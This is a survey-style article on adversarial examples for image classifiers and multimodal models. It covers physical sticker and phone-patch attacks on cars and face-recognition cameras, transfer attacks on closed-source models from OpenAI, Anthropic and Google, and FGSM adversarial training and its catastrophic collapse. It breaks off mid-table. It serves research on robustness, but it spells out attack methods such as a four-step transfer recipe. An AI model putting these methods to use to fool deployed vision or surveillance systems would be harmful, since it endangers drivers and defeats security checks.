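| ε | FGSM | FGSM with camera | PGD | PGD with camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Six pictures are too few to estimate precise rates, but when PGD used the camera, the classifier got all six wrong at three consecutive values of ε. The method is laborious because every step needs a new printout and photo, and the whole experiment took 113 of them. The resulting images also aren't guaranteed to work from other distances or angles.

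### Disturbances that the attacker did not expect

EOT prepares an image for the transformations the attacker anticipates. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prepare it for unanticipated ones too. Their attack, IGSA, adds random noise to the image and uses the gradient to adjust the noise so that it weakens the attack as much as possible. IGSA then changes the image to withstand that noise, and repeats the process.

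They tested targeted attacks on ImageNet at ε = 16 and applied the disturbances digitally. Most of the attacks succeeded nearly every time without a disturbance. The table shows success rates on a vision transformer. "Combined" means a slight enlargement, a 5° rotation and a change of perspective.

| Attack | Blur | JPEG | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.3% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD with EOT | 87.6% | 89.2% | 26.7% |
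| IGSA | 92.2% | 91.9% | 27.0% |

Ordinary PGD is as fragile as the iterative attacks of 2016. Most of the improvement comes from EOT. IGSA adds little on this network, though on ResNet34 it raised the success rate under the combined change from 22.9% to 50.8%. IGSA takes about 17 times as long as PGD.

Untargeted attacks held up much better. Plain PGD still fooled the transformer on 59.4% of images under a harsher combination of changes, though a 45° rotation with strong distortion probably causes many errors even without an attack.

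### Tests on commercial products

Attacks that succeed in the laboratory have only partly carried over to products. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate close to 80% for printed traffic-sign patches photographed at several distances and angles, though against a known classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published sticker attacks on four car models from leading brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against one car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

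Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach, which is a stricter condition than the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had imagined. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. But memory can't explain all the failures, since every attack also failed on the one car without it, and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

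*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should test a whole surveillance system instead of an isolated model.

A face-recognition camera proved easier to fool. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers hold a phone displaying an adversarial patch near their mouths. The researchers had no access to the camera's own network, so they computed the patches on three other face-recognition networks. In 125 trials per method, the commercial camera failed to identify the volunteer 56% of the time with one version of the patch and 48% with another, compared with 24% to 28% for older attacks. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face doesn't explain the result. The patches are plainly visible, though, and a guard beside the camera would notice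 somebody holding up a phone.

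## Do the perturbed images fool models the attacker has never seen?

An attacker who doesn't have a classifier's weights can try a transfer attack, which has four steps.

1. Download a model that does a similar job, or train one on similar pictures. This is the source model.
2. Use its weights to compute an adversarial example, with FGSM or an iterative method.
3. Check that the image fools the source model, and discard it if it doesn't. This step is optional.
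4. Give the image to the victim model.

A transfer attack requires neither the victim model's gradients nor trial queries to it. It can work because models trained on similar data respond to many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that raises one model's loss often raises another's.

### Counting transfers

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer only on images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it:

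$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{images that fooled the source and that the victim also gets wrong}}{\text{images that fooled the source}}$$

Suppose the source gets 80 of 100 pictures right and the attack fools it on 50 of those 80. If the victim misclassifies 20 of the 50, the transfer rate is 40%.

The victim's plain error rate covers all 100 altered pictures, including those that failed to fool the source and those the victim would have got wrong even unaltered. This rate matters to an attacker who sends every altered picture, while the transfer rate matters to one who carries out step 3 and sends only pictures that have already fooled the source.

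### Four Inception networks

The 2016 experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 and four networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 that started from different random weights and were trained on the images in a different order. The other two were an Inception v3 with a different activation function and the newer Inception v4. Each network served in turn as the source of the perturbed images and as the target.

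| Attack | Transfer rate between the two copies | Transfer rate from the v3 networks to v4 | Victim's error rate between the two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56–58% | 47–52% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 41–46% | 30–33% | 50–51% |
| Least-likely class, iterative | 13–15% | 9–10% | 32–35% |

The more often an attack fooled the source network, the smaller the share of its successes that transferred to other networks. The iterative least-likely-class method fooled its source almost every time, but only about one in seven of its successful images also fooled a second network with the same architecture. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step methods are best for black-box attacks.

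FGSM's advantage looks much smaller in the error rates. The other copy misclassified 52% of the pictures after FGSM altered all of them, and 50% or 51% after the basic iterative method did. With 1,000 pictures, that difference is well within sampling error.

A rough count shows how the two measures can disagree. It assumes that each copy gets 78 of every 100 unaltered pictures right, as Inception v3 did on the full test set, and that pictures the source gets wrong before the attack stay wrong after it. For attacks from one copy to the other, the published rates give these numbers per 100 pictures.

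| Attack | Pictures that fool the source | Transfer rate | Pictures that fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43 | 56% | 24 |
| Basic iterative | 56 | 46% | 26 |
| Least-likely class, iterative | 78 | 13% | 10 |

FGSM and the basic method fool both networks on about the same number of pictures. The basic method has a lower transfer rate because it fools the source network on 13 more pictures, which are probably harder to attack, and few of those also fool the second network. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from how one counts success. Counting differently doesn't help the least-likely-class method, which fools both networks on far fewer pictures.

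FGSM keeps an advantage on a stricter test, which counts a mistake only when the correct class drops out of the victim's top five guesses. By this measure, FGSM caused errors on 28% or 29% of all pictures, compared with 17% to 19% for the basic method and 12% or 13% for the least-likely-class method. The error rate without an attack is about 6%. So FGSM pushed the correct class further down the victim's ranking, even though it changed the victim's first choice about as often as the basic method did.

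### Overfitting to the source

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods tend to overfit to the source network's weights. They call this one possible explanation and did not test it.

The word "overfit" comes from training, where a model can learn quirks of its training data that don't hold for new data. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to attacks in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. In their analogy, the source model corresponds to the training data, the perturbation is what is fitted, and the victim model corresponds to the test data.

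The two-input example from the discussion of iterative attacks can illustrate this. The source model's lead for the correct class was 0.5 − a − 0.2b + 2b². The victim model takes the same two inputs, but its lead, 1.2 − a − 0.5b, is linear in b.

| Attack computed on the source | End point (a, b) | Source's lead | Victim's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| FGSM | (1, 1) | 1.3 | −0.3 |
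| Iterative | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The iterative attack brings b back to 0 because of a curve that exists only in the source model, so its image fools the source but not the victim. FGSM misses the curve and produces an image that fools only the victim. The transfer rate would exclude this FGSM image because it never fooled the source, while the victim's error rate would include it.

Overfitting is still the standard explanation for weak transfer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transfer poorly to commercial models because they overfit to the source model, and that they overfit because they rely on the output of its last layer.

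### A larger budget helps more here

Raising ε beyond a few levels fools the source network on few additional images, but it helps the perturbed images transfer to other models. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source rose by less than 1% for every method, but the number that also fooled the victim rose by more than 20%. If the transfer rate at ε = 16 is 56%, it was at most about 47% at ε = 8.

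This would make sense if the two networks' decision boundaries lie at different distances along the same direction. A perturbation that only just crosses the source's boundary may stop short of the victim's, and a larger one in the same direction can cross both. An attacker who can't test against the victim therefore has a reason to use a larger perturbation, even though people are more likely to see it.

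### Three ways to reduce overfitting

If overfitting is the problem, any change that stops an iterative attack from fitting fine details of the source model should improve transfer without much reducing the attack's success on that model. Researchers have tried several such changes and found that they work.

The best known is momentum, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2017 to escape what they saw as a trade-off between an attack's strength and its transferability. With g as the running total of the gradients, the update is

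$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops a single very large gradient from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the old total is kept, and a common choice is 1, which keeps all of it.

Suppose one pixel value has normalised gradients of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 over four steps. The basic method moves it up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With momentum (μ = 1), the method follows the running totals, which are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. These are all positive, so the value moves up every time. Brief reversals in the gradient, which may reflect small bumps in the source model's loss, no longer change the direction. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*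 (2025) gives the same explanation for why momentum improves transfer.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much momentum helps perturbations fool other models, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 16 with ten steps. Perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 21.7% of cases without momentum and 44.3% with it. Both versions fooled Inception v3 itself every time. A variant that computes each gradient at the point where the momentum is about to carry the image fooled Inception v4 in 51.3% of cases.

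*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced another remedy, which is to resize the picture by a random amount and pad its edges before computing the gradient, usually in about half of the steps. Gradients that favor a pattern that works only at one exact size and position then become inconsistent and tend to cancel out. Athalye and colleagues similarly averaged over rotations and lighting for physical objects, but they did so to handle an unknown camera angle rather than an unknown model.

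In Niu and colleagues' tests at ε = 16, attacks computed on ResNet50 with random resizing succeeded 51.3% of the time on average over nine networks, compared with 36.5% for the momentum attack. Including ResNet50 itself among the nine inflates both averages. Without it, the momentum attack averages 28.6%, and random resizing would average about 45%, assuming it fooled ResNet50 nearly every time.

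The attacker can also compute the perturbation on several source models at once, such as by averaging their logits before calculating the loss. A quirk of one network then changes the sign of the gradient at a pixel only if it outweighs the other networks' gradients. Han and colleagues tried this against an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples, which is harder to fool. With momentum, images made on the best of four single sources fooled it 23.8% of the time, and images made on all four together fooled it 47.9% of the time. Using four sources takes about four times as much computation as using one, because the attack needs a gradient from every source at each step.

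### Flat peaks

Some recent methods are based on the shape of the source model's loss surface around the perturbed image. If the victim's loss surface is roughly a shifted copy of the source's, an image on a narrow peak of the source's surface may have a much lower loss on the victim, while one in the middle of a broad plateau still has a high loss if the shift is small.

An attacker can look for broad regions of high loss by averaging the gradient over random points near the current image. Niu and colleagues found that this flattens the loss around the result but can lower its peak, because the random points give unstable directions. They therefore chose each new point partly in the direction of the previous gradient. For images made on ResNet50, this raised the average success rate on the eight other networks from 63.7% to 79.9%. Momentum alone reached 28.6%. The method takes 200 gradients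 per image instead of 10.

How well an attack transfers still depends heavily on the pair of models. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network like ResNet50, while ViT-B is a transformer.

| Source and victim | Momentum | Niu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to DenseNet121 | 54.9% | 95.9% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-B | 11.8% | 60.2% |
| ViT-B to ResNet50 | 41.7% | 80.8% |

How often perturbations transfer depends on which model they were made on, as well as on the difference in architecture. Momentum perturbations made on the transformer fooled ResNet50 more than three times as often as those made on ResNet50 fooled the transformer.

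These success rates are for untargeted attacks. Making an unknown classifier output a chosen label is much harder. When the targeted momentum attack was run on ResNet50, it succeeded 98.1% of the time on that network, 0.2% on DenseNet121 and 0% on the other seven networks. Niu and colleagues' method succeeded 28.6% of the time on DenseNet121 and between 3.4% and 8.6% on the rest.

### Does the sign throw away useful information?

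The attacks described so far all take the sign of a gradient or of a running total. Han and colleagues argue that this loses information about which input values matter most. If the gradient for two values is (0.8, 0.00000001), its sign is (1, 1), although (1, 0) is closer to its direction. They suspect that this inaccuracy leads the search to worse end points and weakens transfer.

Their alternative keeps the sign but varies the size of each move:

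$$\mathrm{rescale}(g_i) = c\;\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g_i| - m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log₂|g| over all input values, and c is usually 2. The logarithm spreads out gradient entries that are all close to zero, and σ keeps the result between 0 and c. In the two-value example, the logarithms are about −0.3 and −26.6, which standardise to 1 and −1. The rescaled gradient is (1.46, 0.54), so the first value moves nearly three times as far as the second.

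The table gives success rates on Inception v4 for perturbations computed on Inception v3. "Averaging" means the attacker averages the gradient over 13 nearby points, and "transformations" means random resizing combined with shifting and brightness changes.

| Attack | With the sign | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Basic iterative with averaging | 43.9% | 60.3% |
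| Momentum with transformations | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| Momentum with transformations and averaging | 91.9% | 93.3% |

Rescaling helps weak attacks a lot but strong ones very little. The last gain, 1.4 points, could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 pictures, although Han and colleagues found small gains in the same direction with other source networks.

The argument from direction is weaker than these results suggest. An L∞ limit lets each input value change by the full amount regardless of the others, so a smaller angle with the gradient doesn't by itself give (1, 0) an advantage over (1, 1). The sign of the gradient's tiny second entry may be little better than a guess on a different model, but moving that input value in a random direction hardly helps or hurts the attack on average.

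Step length may explain part of the gain. The sign attack took ten steps of 1.6 levels, just enough to reach the limit of 16, so a pixel value that reversed direction even once couldn't reach it. With c = 2, rescaling lets values with large gradients move nearly twice as far in each step, which leaves room for corrections. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of keeping the gradient's relative sizes.

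Longer steps aren't always better, though. Against an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples, the momentum attack with transformations succeeded 64.7% of the time with the sign, 67.5% with c = 2 and 54.7% with c = 5. Han and colleagues suggest that large values of c cause more clipping. Attacks still use the sign, including the strongest 2026 attack described below.

### Commercial models that describe pictures

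Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in sentences.

In 2025 the older methods had little effect on models from these three companies. Niu and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet50, Inception v3 and ViT-B together, then gave the altered pictures to five of the companies' models. The models classified 79.2% of the clean pictures correctly and 74.7% of those altered with the momentum method. Niu and colleagues' own method lowered accuracy to 47.5%.

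In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues went further in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, trying to make the models describe a picture of the attacker's choice. They paired 1,000 source pictures with 1,000 unrelated target pictures and altered each source picture by at most 16 levels, using only image encoders whose weights are public. Their published algorithm takes small steps along the sign of the gradient and clips the total change to that limit, so it uses the same update as the basic iterative method with a different loss.

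The victim model was asked to describe the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated how similar the two descriptions were from 0 to 1, and the attack counted as a success if the score was at least 0.5.

| Company | Models in the main test | Success rate | Newer models, August 2026 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% |
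| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% |
| OpenAI | – | – | GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | – | – |
| Average | | 75.0% | | 66.7% |

The best earlier attack in the comparison averaged 58.9% on the six models in the main test and 45.2% on the five newer ones.

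The newer models' average is lower partly because three of the five are OpenAI models, which had the lowest rates in both groups. If each of the three companies counts equally, the average falls only from 75.0% to about 71.9%. OpenAI's models became more resistant, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than either of the older Google models.

A threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient. The instructions to GPT-4o reserve scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or leave out details. The average score was 0.60 in the main test and 0.54 for the newer models, so many successes were probably descriptions of the right subject with some details missing or wrong. But the judge rarely passed unrelated descriptions, since two weak attacks tested with the same budget, pictures and judge had average success rates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

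JPEG compression was a weak defence. In a smaller test with 100 pairs per model, compressing the images at quality 75 lowered the average attack success rate on the six main models from 85.5% to 80.3%. The strongest of six clean-up methods lowered it to 58.7%. The smaller sample was easier to attack than the full set of 1,000 pairs, where the average success rate was 75.0%, so the drops are more informative than the rates themselves.

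People usually noticed the change at ε = 16 in Shah and colleagues' study, although papers on these attacks often describe the changes as invisible. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, call such perturbations imperceptible and use the same budget of 16 levels. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) states that limiting the change to each pixel value keeps the altered picture "visually indistinguishable" from the original.

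The noise in Jia and colleagues' pictures may be somewhat fainter than that budget suggests. They report image quality for only three examples, whose peak signal-to-noise ratio averages 30.9 decibels. FGSM would produce the same ratio at an ε of about 7. People who know what to look for can often see noise of that strength too, but Jia and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the changes were visible.

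## If a model resists the one-step attack, is it robust?

A classifier can score well against FGSM and still get almost every image wrong under an iterative attack at the same ε. FGSM tests only one altered version of each image, out of the vast number that ε allows. The gap in accuracy can be especially wide for models trained on FGSM examples, because they may learn to classify that one version correctly while still misclassifying others.

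### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on clean and FGSM images together, giving equal weight to the loss on each:

$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),\; y\big)$$

For every batch of images, the training algorithm computes new perturbations against the current weights, then changes the weights to lower this combined loss. The sign function is flat on either side of zero, so its derivative gives no information about how the perturbation changes with the weights. Each update therefore treats the perturbation as fixed.

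For a two-class linear classifier, we can write the result exactly. Let the score be s = w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1, so that the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). FGSM lowers ys by ε‖w‖₁, and the loss on the altered image is

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 - y s)\big)$$

In the earlier example with four inputs, ‖w‖₁ was 7, so training at ε = 0.12 in effect uses a score of −0.14 instead of 0.70. FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, so a linear classifier that resists it is robust at that ε, but a deep network that resists it may not be.

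On MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error at 86.2%, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbation. Error on clean digits also fell, from 1.14% to about 0.78%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Kurakin and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet in 2016. They altered half the images in each training batch with the one-step least-likely-class method, using ε up to 16. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 at ε = 16.

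| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Least-likely class, one step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Least-likely class, iterative | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on one-step examples nearly removed the effect of the one-step attack and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one point. But it gave almost no protection against the iterative version, and the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, without success, and suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues later made such training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

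### Reading the label from the perturbation

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack seemed to improve the network's accuracy, which was 76.6% on clean images, 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8 and 87.0% at ε = 16. At ε = 16, at least 5,200 of the 50,000 test images were therefore misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it.

Label leaking occurs because the attacker uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s is the extreme case, because every 3 receives one pattern and every 7 receives its opposite. A model trained on such images could ignore the digit and classify the pattern.

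Label leaking disappeared with the least-likely-class method, which doesn't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. It was too small to notice on MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues' network leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the model's predicted label instead of the true label, but this changes the perturbation only for images that the model gets wrong. A model that has learned to recognise FGSM patterns could still do so on the images it gets right. Accuracy above the clean level is a clear sign of label leaking, but leaking can therefore also occur when accuracy is below that level.

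### When the gradient misleads the attacker

In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist near the image, but the model's gradient doesn't lead to them. We can produce this effect in the four-input classifier by multiplying all the weights by 200. The original input's score rises from 0.7 to 140, but no input changes class, because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

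The probability of class B is now about e^(−140), or 1.6 × 10^(−61). The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10^(−45), so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The input gradient is proportional to that probability, so every entry is also zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. The model appears to resist the attack, but the old perturbation of (−0.12, +0.12, −0.12, +0.12) still works and gives a score of −28.

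An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by 200 before applying the softmax, or by maximising a difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy. Masking can also happen when the gradient is nonzero. In the two-input example of the iterative method, the gradient at the original image was nonzero but pointed the wrong way for one of the inputs, so FGSM failed, although four short steps succeeded.

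One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack of the same kind, since an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM images computed using its own weights, but 19.6% of those computed using an ordinary network's weights. The gap is small, but too large to be chance if both figures come from the full test set of 10,000 digits.

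*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) put a random step before the FGSM step, so the attack doesn't depend on the gradient at the original image. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) recounts how weak tests made many defences look secure until stronger attacks defeated them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) was among the first papers to defeat large numbers of these defences.

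### A sudden collapse during training

Wong and colleagues wanted to make adversarial training faster. Training with N-step PGD takes about N times as long as ordinary training, while FGSM needs only one extra backward pass per image. They found that a small change made FGSM training work, though most researchers had dismissed it as ineffective. Their version starts from a random point within the budget, takes one sign step of size α and clips the result.

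The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The test attack was strong, with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, α = 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
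| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. It matches earlier published results for PGD training, which were about 46%, but PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than their method.

The early-stopping result shows that a model gains some robustness during plain FGSM training and then loses it. Wong and colleagues named this loss catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one case at around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

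They also showed that the random start mainly shifts the problem to larger ε. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable ε from 6 to 9, but at ε = 10 accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten-step PGD but set every value of the final perturbation to +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the perturbation values didn't need to vary in size.

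Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For d input values, its root mean square length is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the perturbation's length is about 7.1 levels per value instead of 8, and the linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance. With early stopping, a model trained with a plain FGSM step of 7 levels and no randomness reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a plain step of 8. The formula also fits the failure at α = 16 in the table, where α = 2ε and the length is back to the full 8 levels.

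### Keeping the gradient steady

FGSM is a good training attack only while the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, which compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point x + u:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x + u, y)\big)\big], \qquad \text{each } u_i \text{ random between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon$$

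The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply during the collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low alignment, and they reported that it prevented collapse even at large budgets.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found GradAlign less reliable in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In all three of their GradAlign runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, accuracy under PGD fell to 0%. Differences in the training set-up may explain this, but a remedy that depends on the set-up needs checking in each new one.

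*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) groups many of the other remedies by whether they change the step size, the starting point or the loss. Its own method replaces the loss on the altered image with an upper bound that grows with the distance between the clean and altered images' logits.

### Has the model learned to recognise the attack?

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images so that the model learns to output a chosen class whenever an image contains the mark. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, and the collapsed model uses that pattern as a trigger for the correct class. The effect resembles label leaking but appears suddenly.

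One collapsed network, trained at ε = 16 with random starts, correctly classified 80.8% of clean images, 76.6% of FGSM images and none of the images altered with ten-step PGD. With an added loss term that discouraged perturbations from resembling the average perturbation for their class, training no longer collapsed, and the final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34.0%.

They also found that collapsed networks contain outlying weights, far larger than the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs, whereas an ordinary penalty on all large weights did not. One epoch of training on clean images could also restore stable training in a collapsed network, but they warn that collapse tends to recur.

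Some of their measurements fit the trigger account poorly. Perturbations from a stable network fell into separate groups by class, while those from a collapsed network overlapped almost completely. A strong class-specific trigger would produce the opposite. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation, which is possible but makes the account harder to test.

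### A drift that the training loss doesn't register

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the event at a much finer scale. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that most of the fall happened within 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

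In another run, Pan compared two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0. Images that the network had classified by the narrowest margins tended to lose robustness first.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, updated after every batch:

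$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

The average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, so 75 batches account for less than 4% of it. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the event. Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the whole line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, so training does almost nothing to push the weights back.

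The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. This threshold separates healthy runs, which never dipped by more than 6.5 points, from collapses, which all began with a dip of at least 9.6. The timing of the reset matters. One run finished at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8. When the threshold was 10, the same run reset one epoch later, after the average had absorbed some of the drift, and finished at 7.9%.

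Pan combined the reset with a more elaborate one-step method, which penalises differences between the logits of clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%. However, the reset took effect in only one of its four runs, and Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

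The fix does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan's argument that the weights wander at random assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but Pan accepts that it does have one in plain FGSM training. The measurements show convincingly why training fails to recover, but not what initially pushes the weights towards collapse.

### Training at one fixed distance

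*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) offers an answer based on step size. If every perturbation has the same size, the model can lower its loss at that distance from the image without lowering it in between. In a collapsed network trained at ε = 8, accuracy under FGSM fell sharply at ε = 2 but stayed high at ε = 6, so the network had fitted only part of the line that FGSM follows.

Their method adapts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let p be the signs of the gradient g at the start of the step, and let g′ be the gradient at its end. The ratio r compares the slope of the loss along the step at the two points:

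$$r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - r}\right) \quad \text{for } r < 1$$

If the slope hasn't changed, r is 1 and the method uses its largest step, 16 levels when ε = 8. With the paper's setting of α₀ = 0.02, or 5.1 levels, the step is about 10 levels if the slope has halved and 5 if it has fallen to zero. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*, so the distance varies further.

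Training already produces g, and extending the usual backward pass to the input layer gives g′, so these measurements add almost no computation. The cosine between the two gradients also provides an early warning. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before a gap between the FGSM and PGD accuracies became visible. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies another warning sign, the appearance of a few training images on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

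On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, plain FGSM training scored 0.4% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which starts from larger random noise and leaves out the clipping, scored 1.9%, and the adaptive method scored 35.5%. N-FGSM does well on CIFAR-10, so success there is weak evidence that a remedy will work on other data.

The trigger, weight-drift and fixed-distance accounts may all describe the same event. For example, a model could learn to recognise perturbations of one size through weight changes that hardly affect the training loss. A remedy's success doesn't show which account is right, because remedies based on different explanations all prevent collapse in some settings.

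### One-step and multi-step training compared

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same networks with more than 20 methods, using the same number of epochs and no extra data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
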